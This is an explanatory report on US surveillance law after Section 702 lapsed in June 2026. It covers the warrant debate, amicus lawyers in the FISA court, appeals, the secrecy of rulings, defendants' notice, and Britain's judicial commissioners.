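Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. In April the House had passed a version lasting until 2029 by 235 to 191, but on 5 June a Senate vote to take it up failed 47 to 52. Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that negotiations stopped after President Trump chose Bill Pulte as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 198 to 218, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026).

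The collection continued because Congress had provided that existing orders would stay in force until they expired, even if Section 702 lapsed. The court had approved the latest certifications in March 2026, so companies must keep handing over communications until March 2027. Senator Chuck Grassley warned that this was not certain and that companies might go to court. In WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center replied that the surveillance court must resolve such a challenge within thirty days and that a company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

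The early evidence favours Goitein. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not caused a substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to cooperate. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December 2026, reports that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but that its inclusion was still undecided as of 18 November.

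Since the lapse, a single yearly approval from the court has been the programme's only basis. The judge who signed it in March was reviewing rules under a law that Congress was expected to renew, and had no power to decide whether the programme should exist.

### The case for a warrant

Critics want the government to get a judge's approval before it reads an American's communications. The government needed no warrant to collect the messages of the cousin in Lisbon because he is a foreigner abroad. But if an agent then searches those messages for the woman in Washington, they argue, he is investigating an American with messages he would have needed a court order to collect from her directly. Goitein (2026) told the Senate in January that Congress should not renew the law without closing this "loophole".

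The second argument rests on the FBI's record. Internal approval and audits failed to prevent the 278,000 improper searches, and later missed the filter tool. The Brennan Center concludes that the FBI and the Justice Department cannot be trusted to police themselves. Some judges and officials have moved toward the critics' position. In 2023 a majority of PCLOB recommended that the surveillance court approve the terms used to search for Americans. A federal trial court later held that such searches ordinarily require a warrant, according to the digital-rights group EFF. In April 2024 a warrant amendment failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

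Opponents reply that the government already holds the messages lawfully. Three federal appeals courts have ruled that collecting an American's side of a foreign target's conversations needs no warrant, and the surveillance court treats later searches as part of the same programme. This argument is weaker than it looks because collecting messages and searching them for a particular American raise separate questions. Congress accepted the difference in 2018 when it required rules for searching.

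Their practical objection is stronger. Suppose the FBI hears that a foreign spy is interested in someone at the woman's company. It wants to check whether he has contacted her, perhaps so that it can warn her. It has no probable cause to think she is a foreign agent, and she may be the intended victim. A warrant rule based on probable cause would block the search when it could be most useful. The PCLOB staff say officials told them that searches for Americans had helped stop threats to human life and critical infrastructure. The evidence is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether a court order would have come too late.

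Advocates can meet part of this objection with exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent. Court approval of search terms, which PCLOB's majority recommended in 2023, also does not have to mean a full criminal warrant. Advocates can choose a lower standard, such as the reasonable articulable suspicion that judges required for phone-record searches in 2014. This would allow more useful searches, but the judge would again rely on facts the FBI chose.

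The court's workload would depend on whether agents need approval to run a search or only to read its results. The court received 257 applications for traditional surveillance and searches in 2025, so approving all 7,413 FBI searches for Americans would multiply its caseload by nearly thirty. The Brennan Center's proposal would require an order only when an agent wants to read what a search has found, so searches that return nothing would not need one. Agents would probably also make fewer weak requests, as NSA analysts seem to have done in 2014. The caseload would grow by much less under this proposal, though the published figures don't show by how much.

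The House bill would instead have moved approval from FBI supervisors to FBI lawyers, required the Director of National Intelligence's office to review every FBI search for an American each month, and created criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. These changes would have made violations riskier for agents but left the decision to search inside the executive branch.

Any of these rules would apply only to what the agencies recognise as a search. An agent who clicked on the woman's name in the FBI's menu in 2024 would not have thought he needed even his supervisor's approval, so he would not have asked a judge for a warrant.

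## Outside lawyers in a closed court

Sending more searches to the surveillance court would not change whom its judges hear from. Some members of Congress were concerned about one-sided hearings in 1978, when Representative George Danielson asked who would be "the counter-advocate" once the executive branch applied for a warrant. Patel and Koreh, in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, write that most of Congress was reassured by the similarity to ordinary search warrants, which judges also issue after hearing one side. The comparison became much weaker when the court began approving whole programmes, because a programme's rules can affect millions of people rather than the one suspect a warrant concerns.

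### Yahoo's challenge and other early opposition

Between 1979 and Snowden's leaks in 2013, outsiders filed only two known briefs, both in the 2002 appeal over the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations. The groups that filed them, led by the ACLU and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, knew about the case only because the lower court's opinion had become public. The Court of Review ruled for the government, holding that any "measurable" foreign intelligence purpose was enough for an order, even if the FBI mainly wanted a prosecution. The groups asked the Supreme Court to let them join the case so that they could appeal, and it refused in March 2003.

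Yahoo was in a stronger position than the civil liberties groups because the government's orders were addressed to it, so it could appeal in its own name. The orders came under the Protect America Act, the 2007 forerunner of Section 702, which the government used to order companies to hand over foreigners' communications without individual court orders. Yahoo resisted, lost in the surveillance court and appealed. Its lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, was the only private lawyer known to have appeared before the Court of Review until 2015.

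On 22 August 2008 the Court of Review ruled against Yahoo. It held that the government needs no warrant when it seeks foreign intelligence for national security and targets foreign powers or their agents whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. The surveillance must still be reasonable, and the judges tested that by weighing the government's interests against people's privacy. They described the interest in national security as being of the "highest order of magnitude", which made it hard for privacy to outweigh it.

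The one company that fought the government with its own lawyer and a right of appeal lost its case, which is some evidence that the court's rulings do not depend only on whether an opposing lawyer takes part. The loss also made things harder for later opponents, because the surveillance court has cited the 2008 decision ever since when it rejects arguments that a warrant is required.

### Why Congress did not create a public advocate

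After Snowden's leaks, members of Congress proposed several ways to have someone argue against the government before the court. The most ambitious bills would have set up an independent office whose head could join cases, demand documents, ask judges to reconsider old orders and appeal unfavorable rulings.

In March 2014 the Congressional Research Service warned that some of these powers might be unconstitutional, because federal courts decide disputes between parties who have something at stake, and a public advocate who appeals has suffered no injury of her own.

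Judge John Bates, who had ruled against the NSA in 2011 and now ran the federal courts' administrative office, had already objected to an independent adversary in January on practical grounds. Government lawyers who appear without an opponent owe the judge a special duty of candour, which includes disclosing facts that hurt their case. Bates argued that they would disclose less if an independent adversary could also read what they told the judge. He presented this as the view of the judiciary, but Alex Kozinski, chief judge of a federal appeals court, wrote to Congress to disapprove of Bates's letters. In August Bates endorsed a milder version of the proposal from the House, most of which became law in 2015.

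### How a judge appoints an amicus

Under the 2015 law, the outside lawyer advises the judge as an amicus, or "friend of the court," and does not represent anyone. The two courts name a panel of at least five people with expertise in privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or a similar field. Each must be eligible for a security clearance. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can suggest names.

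The judge must appoint someone from the panel if she thinks an application presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless she finds that an appointment is "not appropriate". She does not have to explain that finding. In any other case she may appoint anyone she likes, including an organisation or a technical expert. Outsiders can ask to file a brief, but they rarely know that a case exists.

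The amicus receives the application, the relevant precedents and any other material the judge considers relevant, subject to the rules on classified information. She can argue for privacy, explain a technology or address whatever else the judge has asked about, and the judge can confine her to particular questions. She cannot appeal the decision, but the surveillance court can itself send a legal question to the Court of Review, which may then appoint its own amicus.

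A 2016 case about digits typed after a call connects shows how this works. Suppose the FBI has an order to log the numbers dialled from 202-555-0143, which does not require probable cause. If the woman using that phone calls her bank and then types in her account number, the equipment records those digits too. Since 2006 the surveillance court had let the government collect them, because no technology could separate them from dialled numbers, but had generally barred investigators from using them. Federal courts in criminal cases had uniformly refused to treat such digits as mere dialling data.

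The government filed its request on 21 January 2016, one day before the earlier order ran out. The judge found an amicus "not appropriate" because nobody could have prepared an argument in time. She let the collection continue and sent the question to the Court of Review, which appointed Zwillinger, by then a member of the amicus panel. He argued that Congress had excluded the contents of communications from this kind of order, so the government could not collect them at all. The court disagreed, reasoning that Congress knew the technology was imperfect and that the ban on using the digits protected people well enough.

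### How often judges ask for help

The courts must report each year how many amici they appointed. Patel and Koreh collected the table's totals for 2015 to 2019 from the official reports, and the 2024 total comes from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

| Year | Appointments | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from June) | 4 | Preston Burton, Kenneth Cuccinelli, Amy Jeffress |
| 2016 | 1 | Marc Zwillinger |
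| 2017 | 0 | |
| 2018 | 9 | Jonathan Cedarbaum, John Cella, Laura Donohue and Amy Jeffress (twice each), Ben Johnson |
| 2019 | 2 | Ben Johnson, David Kris |
| 2024 | 7 | Amy Jeffress, David Kris, Steven Lane, W. Kirby Mayo, Marc Zwillinger |

There are fewer cases than appointments because the reports count each lawyer separately in each court. Three lawyers who argue the same case in both courts count as six appointments. The nine appointments in 2018 cover only five cases.

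Even so, the court appoints few amici for its workload. In 2017 it received 1,614 applications and appointed none. John Cline, a criminal defence lawyer, resigned from the panel that December because he had received no cases in over two years. Low numbers do not prove that judges are avoiding amici, because in most applications the judge only has to decide whether the facts fit a settled rule. Cases that raise a new legal question are a fairer test, and Patel and Koreh found three published rulings on such questions in which judges appointed no one.

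The first ruling on whether to appoint an amicus came two weeks after the 2015 law passed. Section 215 had lapsed just before Congress enacted the replacement, and Judge Dennis Saylor had to decide whether the power to collect phone records in bulk had survived. He accepted that the question was novel or significant, but held that an amicus is "not appropriate" when the legal question is relatively simple or has only one reasonable answer. This reasoning is circular, because the judge decides that there is only one reasonable answer after hearing only from the government.

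In December 2015 Judge Thomas Hogan approved the first request for call records under the new law. A judge had to approve each suspect's number, but the NSA used its own databases to help decide which numbers counted as the suspect's contacts. It then collected those people's records too. An amicus might have asked what the NSA counted as a contact, but Hogan's published opinion gives no sign that he considered appointing one to address this. He decided that he did not need an amicus on a separate question about when the NSA had to destroy records.

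The third ruling affected far more people. In October 2016 the government disclosed that NSA analysts had been searching for Americans in upstream data, although the court had banned such searches in 2011. Judge Rosemary Collyer criticised the agency's "lack of candor" and extended the old approval for several months while the agency fixed the problem. In April 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mention a target, and she lifted the ban on searching the remaining upstream data for Americans. She did not appoint an amicus or make the finding that the law requires when a judge declines to appoint one. Lack of time is unlikely to be the reason, since the review had already run months past its usual date.

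Amici can also affect cases in which they never appear. A handful of times, the court has told the government that it was considering appointing an amicus, and the government has then withdrawn its request or changed it to remove the new legal question. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports no such instance in 2024. Withdrawing or changing the requests may have spared some people unlawful surveillance, but it also left the legal questions undecided, so the government could raise them again before a different judge.

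### What amici have changed

Patel and Koreh assessed the system by whether judges appointed amici in the important cases and whether the court then became less likely to side with the government. They found the record "mixed at best". The court mostly rejected amici's legal arguments, especially those based on rulings by ordinary courts, and it forced changes on the government only when the evidence of violations was overwhelming.

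Their evidence has large gaps. They knew of 13 cases with amici up to early 2020, but could read the court's decision in only nine and the amici's briefs in six. The executive branch decides what to declassify, so an amicus may have won a case that remains secret. Both authors have worked at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on surveillance. Under their second standard, a ruling for the government counts as a failure even if the government had the better argument. Their account of what happened in each case is more useful than the overall score.

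Some amici made no difference. In June 2015 Cuccinelli, a former attorney general of Virginia, relied on the Second Circuit's ruling that bulk collection was unlawful. Judge Michael Mosman replied that the ruling did not bind his court and that Congress knew about the collection and had chosen to let it continue for another 180 days. Later that year Burton urged the court to ask the government who could see the old phone records and how it stored them. The court let the government keep the records for three more months without addressing his arguments.

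Jeffress, a former federal prosecutor, had more success with a smaller request. In 2015 she told Judge Hogan that the FBI's freedom to search Section 702 data was "virtually unrestricted". Civil liberties groups wanted a warrant rule, but she asked only that agents write down their reasons before searching for an American, as NSA and CIA staff already did. Hogan refused, though he ordered the FBI to report certain searches to him. Three years later, after the court had learned of tens of thousands of improper searches, Judge Boasberg adopted a version of her proposal. The evidence of abuse seems to have persuaded the court after argument alone had failed. Because an amicus had already worked out the remedy, the judge did not have to devise one or wait for the government to suggest it.

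In the same 2018 case, amici won a legal point without changing the result. Congress had just required the government to notify it before resuming the collection of messages that mention a target but are not to or from one. The government's lawyers argued that this requirement applied only to upstream data. Boasberg agreed with the amici that it also covered data obtained from internet companies, but he found that it did not apply to the NSA's new form of collection. He still ordered the NSA to explain how it would limit that collection to messages to and from targets, and to report on whether it had done so.

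The clearest success for an amicus concerns the vetting of travellers. In 2024 Congress let the agencies search Section 702 data to vet foreigners who want to come to the United States, even if they are not suspected of anything. Suppose the cousin in Lisbon applies to visit the woman in Washington. A search for him brings up her messages, and an official who asked only about him could learn her name and what she wrote. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, which summarises a staff report by the oversight board, an amicus drew the court's attention to this risk and new limits followed. The NSA now generally passes on an American's information only if it is necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking and seems to contain significant foreign intelligence, so the woman's name would normally be left out of the reply.

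This account is second-hand, and much of the detail is classified. It is more convincing because the blog's author supports Section 702 and dislikes the result, worrying that the limits are "overkill". If the cousin's messages tied him to an American drug smuggler, border officials might need the smuggler's name, and it is unclear whether a name alone would count as significant intelligence. The amicus may therefore have protected many innocent people but withheld useful information in a few cases. A judge who had heard only from the agencies would have been less likely to consider that trade-off.

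### What Congress changed in 2024

An amicus now normally takes part in the kind of review that produced the vetting limits. Before 2024, a judge reviewing the yearly Section 702 certifications had to consider appointing an amicus only if she thought they raised a new or significant legal question. The 2024 law requires her to appoint at least one panel member for each review unless she finds that an appointment is not appropriate or is likely to cause "undue delay". Under this rule, Collyer would have had to appoint an amicus in 2017 or make one of those findings. The court made neither finding in 2024, and the oversight board's staff say that amici now comment on all the yearly certifications.

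Congress also restricted amici in the same law. Goitein (2026) told the Senate that Congress had made the court more one-sided by limiting the issues amici may address and tilting their selection towards former government personnel. An amicus who may answer only the judge's questions cannot point out a question the judge has missed, which is often the most valuable thing an outsider can do. In the vetting case, the danger to the woman in Washington came from the answer to a question about somebody else.

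Both restrictions have reasonable arguments in their favor. The judge has a deadline for the yearly review, and an amicus free to raise anything could use up the time reopening matters that the court settled years ago. People who have worked in an agency know how its systems operate, so they are better able to notice when an official's description leaves something out, and many already hold clearances. Patel and Koreh acknowledge such practical reasons but point out that the government has cleared private lawyers to defend terrorism suspects and prisoners at Guantánamo.

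Their deeper worry is that former officials tend to assume that most of the surveillance is lawful. When they wrote, three of the panel's five lawyers had held senior national-security or legal posts in the Justice Department. Jeffress told the court in 2015 that she did not see herself as "a privacy and civil liberties advocate, broadly speaking". Yet she obtained more than Cuccinelli or Zwillinger did with their broader challenges. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to the FBI's later violations rather than her approach. A panel of only people like her would still be unlikely to tell the court that a whole programme was illegal.

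### Delay, secrecy and the absent client

Saylor suggested in 2015 that expense or delay could justify doing without an amicus. In a real emergency this must be right, because a suspect may leave the country while the lawyers write their briefs. But the government often controls the timing. In the 2016 case about dialled digits, it filed one day before its order expired, which left the judge no time for an amicus. A government that wanted to avoid outside scrutiny could do the same, though nothing shows that this was its motive here. The court's own solution is to let existing surveillance continue for a while and hear the amicus before settling the law, which seems sensible.

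Bates's worry about candour is harder to test, because nobody can count the facts that the government would have disclosed to a judge alone. His argument assumes that officials are candid when they have no opponent. But judges received false information with no opponent present, both when the FBI submitted the 75 faulty applications disclosed in 2000 and when the NSA misdescribed the alert list. Withdrawn requests are the best sign that the government behaves differently when an amicus is likely, but in those cases it gave up or narrowed what it was asking for, which is different from hiding facts about a request it still wanted approved.

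The lack of a client is a more serious weakness. If the court appointed an amicus for the FBI's application about the woman in Washington, the amicus could argue that three meetings with a foreign officer do not make her a spy. But the amicus could not phone the woman to ask about them and so, like the judge, would never learn of her reports to the CIA. This may be one reason Patel and Koreh found no amicus in any published case about a traditional order against an individual. When the court wanted outside advice after the Carter Page report, it asked Kris to review the FBI's procedures in general.

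An amicus is more useful when the dispute is about a proposed rule, because she can work out from the text whom it would affect, without interviewing anyone. Even then, nobody has the right to appeal if she loses. In 2018 the amici told Boasberg that each search of Section 702 data should have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment separately, but he declined to adopt that approach. The question affects searches of whole groups. If the FBI believes one unidentified employee of the woman's company is planning a crime, it may want to search for all 300 people who work there, although it has no reason to suspect 299 of them. Boasberg noted that such batches seemed to conflict with the FBI's own rules but took no particular action against them.

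The government appealed the parts of the ruling it had lost. The Court of Review appointed the same amici to argue those points, but the amici could not ask it to consider the points they had lost.

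## Publication of rulings and appeals to higher courts

A higher court can correct a secret court's mistake by reversing the ruling, but only if somebody brings it the case. The amici, the court's outside advisers, could not appeal in 2018 because the law gives that right to the government and to companies that receive an order. A mistake can also be corrected if the government publishes the ruling, so that lawyers, journalists and voters can object to it.

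### Appeals in one direction

If a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refuses an FBI application to record someone's calls, the government receives the judge's reasons and can appeal to the Court of Review, and then to the Supreme Court. A person whose calls are recorded under an approved application doesn't know there is a ruling to appeal.

The Court of Review heard its first case, *In re Sealed Case*, in 2002, twenty-four years after Congress created it. That May, all seven judges of the surveillance court had refused to let prosecutors advise on whom to put under surveillance. Reagan notes their worry that the government could avoid the probable-cause test for criminal investigations by describing them as intelligence investigations. The government appealed, and in November three judges overturned the restriction. They held that the surveillance court had misapplied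 its power over minimisation rules and "may well have exceeded the constitutional bounds" on federal courts. Donohue credits this ruling, together with the PATRIOT Act, with bringing down the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations.

The reversal was defensible. Congress had changed the law a year earlier so that foreign intelligence no longer had to be the main purpose of surveillance, and the surveillance court's restriction was hard to reconcile with that change. But the judges could learn from the case only that they had restricted the government too much, because nobody would have appealed if they had restricted it too little.

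Over time this can tilt the law even if the judges are impartial. Suppose they decide 200 new legal questions, of which the government deserves to win 100, and they wrongly refuse the government ten times and wrongly approve its requests ten times. The government appeals its ten wrongful losses and wins them all. Nobody appeals the ten wrongful approvals, so the government wins 110 of the 200 questions, and later judges treat those ten approvals as precedent.

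The government has rarely needed to appeal, because it can usually change an application until the judge accepts it. The Court of Review's 2008 ruling against Yahoo was only its second major decision in thirty years, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Intelligence court unseals wiretapping decision*, and the public saw it months later. The imbalance therefore matters more in the few cases that settle a legal question for everyone than in ordinary cases about one suspect.

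In 2015 Congress provided a partial remedy by allowing a judge of the surveillance court, after ruling, to send a legal question to the Court of Review, which can send one on to the Supreme Court. The 2016 case about digits typed after a call connects reached the Court of Review this way, even though the government had got the order it wanted. But the judge has to think that her own ruling needs checking, so one who is confidently wrong, or who does not notice that the case raises a new issue, will not refer the question.

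### Few defendants learn of the surveillance

The woman in Washington might still get a hearing if she were prosecuted. The government must tell a defendant when it intends to use evidence "obtained or derived from" the surveillance, and she could then ask the trial judge to exclude it.

Few people reach that point. Beller (2022), in *401–Forbidden*, tried to collect every such notice from 1990 to 2020 and found 401, about 13 a year. By her account, the government surveils several hundred thousand people a year under the various parts of the law. Most are foreigners abroad whom it would never put on trial in the United States, so a large gap between the two figures is to be expected. But an American also gets no notice if an agent reads her messages and she is not charged with anything.

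The notice is usually one sentence long. It omits the date of the surveillance, the reason for it, and whether the recipient was the target or only spoke to one. Xiaoxing Xi, a physics professor at Temple University, received one in 2015 after armed FBI agents arrested him at home. Prosecutors accused him of passing a restricted device, a "pocket heater" for making semiconductors, to China. Almost five months later, his lawyers saw the main evidence, which was a diagram of a different, unrestricted device. The government dropped the charges.

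A defendant who gets a notice still can't read the application behind it. Beller found that no defendant had ever seen an application or the sworn statement supporting it. In an ordinary criminal case, a defendant can challenge a search warrant by showing that an officer lied to the judge who issued it. She has to point to the false statement, which is nearly impossible if she can't read the application.

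The FBI intercepted tens of thousands of calls and emails of Sami Al-Hussayen, a computer science student in Idaho, and prosecutors charged him with supporting terrorism through websites he helped run. His lawyers had security clearances but could not discuss the classified recordings with him, and almost all the calls were in Arabic, which the lawyers did not speak. For ten months the government insisted that releasing the recordings would endanger national security, then declassified all of them the weekend before the trial. The jury acquitted him of every terrorism charge and could not agree on the rest.

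Beller found that defendants in these cases won acquittals and dismissals at noticeably higher rates than defendants in other federal terrorism cases. The surveillance court may have approved some weak cases, but the difference could also arise because evidence good enough for an intelligence order can be too weak for a conviction, and because prosecutors may drop a case rather than reveal secrets in court. Few of the defendants challenged the surveillance, and judges ruled against almost all who did.

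People without a notice have almost no way to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a different case from *ACLU v. Clapper*, human rights groups and lawyers argued that the government was probably intercepting their calls to clients and contacts abroad. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that this was happening. One reason it gave was that criminal defendants would receive notices and could challenge the surveillance themselves.

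One group of lawyers did get proof. In a dispute over the frozen assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon, the government mistakenly sent the charity's lawyers a top-secret document that apparently showed surveillance under STELLARWIND. They sued in 2006. As Reagan recounts, a judge barred them from using the document but let them rely on what they remembered of it. They eventually lost on other grounds.

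### The Hasbajrami case

Agron Hasbajrami, an Albanian citizen living legally in Brooklyn, got further than most defendants in challenging surveillance evidence. FBI agents arrested him in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorism. The government told him only in 2014, when he was serving his sentence, that some of the evidence came from surveillance under Section 702. It had begun sending such notices after the 2013 leaks. He withdrew his plea, challenged the evidence and lost, then pleaded guilty again on terms that let him appeal.

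In December 2019 the Second Circuit held that the government had not needed a warrant to collect Agron Hasbajrami's emails with foreign targets. But it also held that searching the stored emails for information about him was a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and had to be reasonable in its own right. The judges did not know enough about the FBI's searches to decide whether they were reasonable, so they sent the case back to the trial court.

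Five years later, the Brooklyn trial judge ruled for Hasbajrami on the main point, holding that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for his messages without a warrant. The ruling did not help him because she let the prosecution keep the evidence, as Locke Step also reports in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a blog post that favours a warrant rule.

The Second Circuit's approach is close to the one the amici urged on Judge Boasberg in 2018, which he rejected when he declined to test each search separately. The Second Circuit heard from a defendant with a personal stake in the outcome and reached a different answer. One case can't prove that the defendant's participation changed the result, and Yahoo and the ACLU both lost cases in which they had their own lawyers. But the case does show that other judges considered a legal question open when the surveillance court had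 treated it as settled.

The surveillance court does not have to follow either ruling and still judges the programme as a whole. The Brooklyn decision came thirteen years after the arrest and does not bind judges elsewhere, so the FBI could go on searching without a warrant.

### Secret rulings before 2013

Until 2013, outsiders could rarely criticise a ruling because they rarely saw one. Donohue counts six public opinions and one public order from the surveillance court and the Court of Review between 1978 and 2012.

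In 2007 the ACLU asked the surveillance court to release rulings about the Bush administration's wiretapping programme. The court refused on national-security grounds. ABA Journal's *In Rare Public Opinion, US Spy Court Keeps Prior Rulings Secret* describes the refusal as the court's third public ruling in 29 years.

Judge Bates's 2011 ruling against part of the NSA's internet collection shows that even a defeat for the government could achieve little while it was secret. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew about the ruling and got permission to reveal that the court had found fault with some surveillance, according to Baker, writing for a privacy research group at New York University. He could not show anyone the text. EFF sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. *Justice Department Fights Release of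 Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance* (Mother Jones, 2013) reported that the department was still fighting the release of the 86-page opinion in June 2013.

That same month, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One was a surveillance court order that made Verizon hand over its customers' call records. The government released Bates's opinion in August, nearly two years after he wrote it.

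### What publication changed

In 2015 Congress required the Director of National Intelligence, working with the Attorney General, to review every ruling that contains a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of it as practicable. If secrecy requires it, the government can publish a summary instead. Congress later set a 180-day limit on the review.

By Donohue's count, the public could read 88 opinions by early 2021, and the government had released 288 orders since 2013. These totals do not show how much is still secret. The Intercept (2016) reported a Brennan Center finding that 25 to 30 significant opinions and orders from 2003 to 2013 remained classified. The ACLU had separately identified 23 secret opinions from press reports and published rulings.

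Publication has most clearly affected the judges' reasoning. Within three months of the leaks, when she could expect outsiders to read her opinion, Judge Eagan explained why she considered the phone-record programme legal. The leaked order also made a lawsuit possible. Because the ACLU was a customer of the company named in the order, it could show that the government was collecting its own phone records. The groups in the *Amnesty* case had lacked such proof. The Second Circuit ruled against the programme in the ACLU's lawsuit.

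These changes followed a leak, and official releases have led to less change. The government released Judge Contreras's April 2022 opinion about a year after he wrote it. By then the FBI had already adopted most of the search rules that Congress made law in 2024, so publication probably did more to keep the new rules in place than to create them.

It also allowed outsiders to check official claims. What they know about the alert list, for example, comes from declassified documents.

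### The suit for a right of access

The ACLU tried to end the executive branch's control over which rulings were published. In 2013, it and a legal clinic at Yale asked the surveillance court for its opinions on bulk collection. They argued that the First Amendment gives the public a right to read the court's legal rulings, with only the redactions that secrecy requires.

In January 2017 Judge Collyer dismissed the request. The court's judges then reconsidered the case together and let it proceed, in what the ACLU called the first decision ever issued by all of them. The ACLU later lost in the surveillance court system, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in November 2021.

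The suit raised the questions of whether the public has a right of access and whether the surveillance court may release its own opinions without the executive branch's permission, according to Americans for Prosperity's *Unlikely allies ask U.S. Supreme Court to hear case on “secret law”*. Americans for Prosperity's foundation, a conservative group, joined the Brennan Center in arguing that the surveillance court does not need permission. The government even claimed that the Supreme Court had no power to review the case, which Justice Neil Gorsuch called "extraordinary" in a dissent that Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined.

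A serious argument for the executive's control over redactions is that a judge who sees one case may not realise that a harmless-looking detail, such as the date an agency learned to intercept a certain kind of message, would alert a foreign spy. But an official reviewing a ruling for secrets may also be reviewing criticism of his own agency, and outsiders can't tell whether he has blacked out secrets or criticism.

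### The March 2026 ruling

The ruling of 17 March 2026, which reportedly treated the agencies' filter tools as searches, was a hard test of the duty to publish, because the government had lost on an important point and Congress was about to vote on renewing Section 702.

The Justice Department gave Congress the classified text in April. Wyden wanted the public to see it before the vote. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, blocked an attempt to write a release requirement into a short extension of the law. The Intercept (2026) reported that he and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, agreed instead to ask for publication within 15 days. The American Prospect (2026) pointed out that officials could decline a request, and 15 May passed without a release.

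On 3 June, two days before the Senate voted, Wyden (2026) told his colleagues that the ruling described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. He had put the details in a classified letter that senators and cleared staff could read in a secure office. Wyden has opposed the programme's current rules for years, so his summary may stress the worst parts, but the public could not compare it with the ruling.

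In July Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, told a Senate committee in writing that he expected the ruling to come out before the legal deadline. The deadline passed on 13 September. On 26 October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded the ruling by 6 November, along with a written explanation naming the officials responsible for the delay, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Press reports from late November mention no reply.

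EPIC had meanwhile requested the ruling under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the complaint EPIC filed in a Washington federal court on 24 November, the intelligence director's office agreed on 15 October to handle the request quickly, then stopped answering emails. The ruling was still secret four days after the filing, Rijo (2026) reported in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. Even if EPIC wins, the government can ask to withhold classified passages, which the Act exempts from release.

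The government may have a good reason for the delay. The ruling presumably describes how the agencies' software works, and the Justice Department is reportedly appealing, so officials may not want to publish a decision they hope to overturn. But the law also let them publish a summary of the legal conclusions, and the administration had already sent Congress talking points about the ruling. The White House, the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office did not answer questions from *Wired*, which investigated the delay.

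While the ruling stayed secret, officials continued to cite the FBI's good compliance record. Eight days after the ruling, a fact sheet credited the bureau with 98.9 per cent compliance in searches for Americans. *Wired* found that none of the seven fact sheets from that month mentioned the court's findings. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, later told a hearing that its searches were "over 99 percent compliant". Jake Laperruque quotes him in *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, and argues that secrecy makes such claims possible. Without the ruling, readers cannot tell which searches the figures leave out. A newspaper's anonymous source disclosed some of the information that Congress intended the publication duty to make public.

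The Justice Department's inspector general had been more careful than Patel. In October 2025 he reported 98.6 per cent compliance for the year to April, but he also reported that the FBI's auditing office was short of staff, and he would not conclude that the bureau's problems were "entirely in the past".

Missing the 180-day limit seems to carry no penalty. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who are responsible for publishing the ruling, have also joined the CIA's director in asking Congress to renew Section 702 by 9 December.

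## How other countries approve secret surveillance

The surveillance court may side with the government because it works in secret, or because of how Congress designed it. Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden also approve surveillance in secret, but their approving bodies work differently. If those bodies approve nearly everything too, the American design is unlikely to be the main cause.

### A judge checks the minister in Britain

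Suppose the woman from Washington travels to London, and MI5, Britain's domestic security service, wants to record her calls on 202-555-0143. The Home Secretary must sign a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it before MI5 can start. In an emergency, MI5 can start before the commissioner decides, but the commissioner must decide within three working days. Parliament created this "double lock" in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Before that, ministers approved such warrants alone.

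The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. Under the Act, she must apply the principles of judicial review, in which a court checks whether an official's decision was lawful without making the decision itself. Critics of the bill warned that this was a weak test, because a court in judicial review often asks only whether any reasonable minister could have made the same decision. In a 2018 notice, the commissioners' office said that they would not limit themselves to that question, since doing so would not give people an independent safeguard, but the Act allows them to defer to ministers more than they say they do.

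The commissioners refused 13 requests in 2024, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) from IPCO, the office that supports them. Eight of the refusals concerned hacking into particular devices, and three concerned retaining confidential lawyer-client material. The commissioners approved all 27 warrants for intercepting communications in bulk. They made about 7,200 decisions on the kinds of request they could refuse, so they refused roughly one in 550.

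The commissioners also asked the applicant for clarification in 93 cases, about 1.3 per cent. In most of these, the applicant supplied enough information or revised the request. The American court changed or denied 39 per cent of its applications in 2025. Part of the gap exists because an American judge can rewrite an order, which counts as a change, while a British commissioner can only approve or refuse the minister's decision.

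A panel of technical experts advises the commissioners, and its members joined inspections in 2024 at agencies including MI5 and GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. IPCO's inspectors also check afterwards how agencies use their powers, which the American court has no staff to do. As a result of these checks, IPCO's report for 2025 disclosed that GCHQ had lost track of thousands of USB sticks, discs and other devices, some of which may hold intercepted data (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*).

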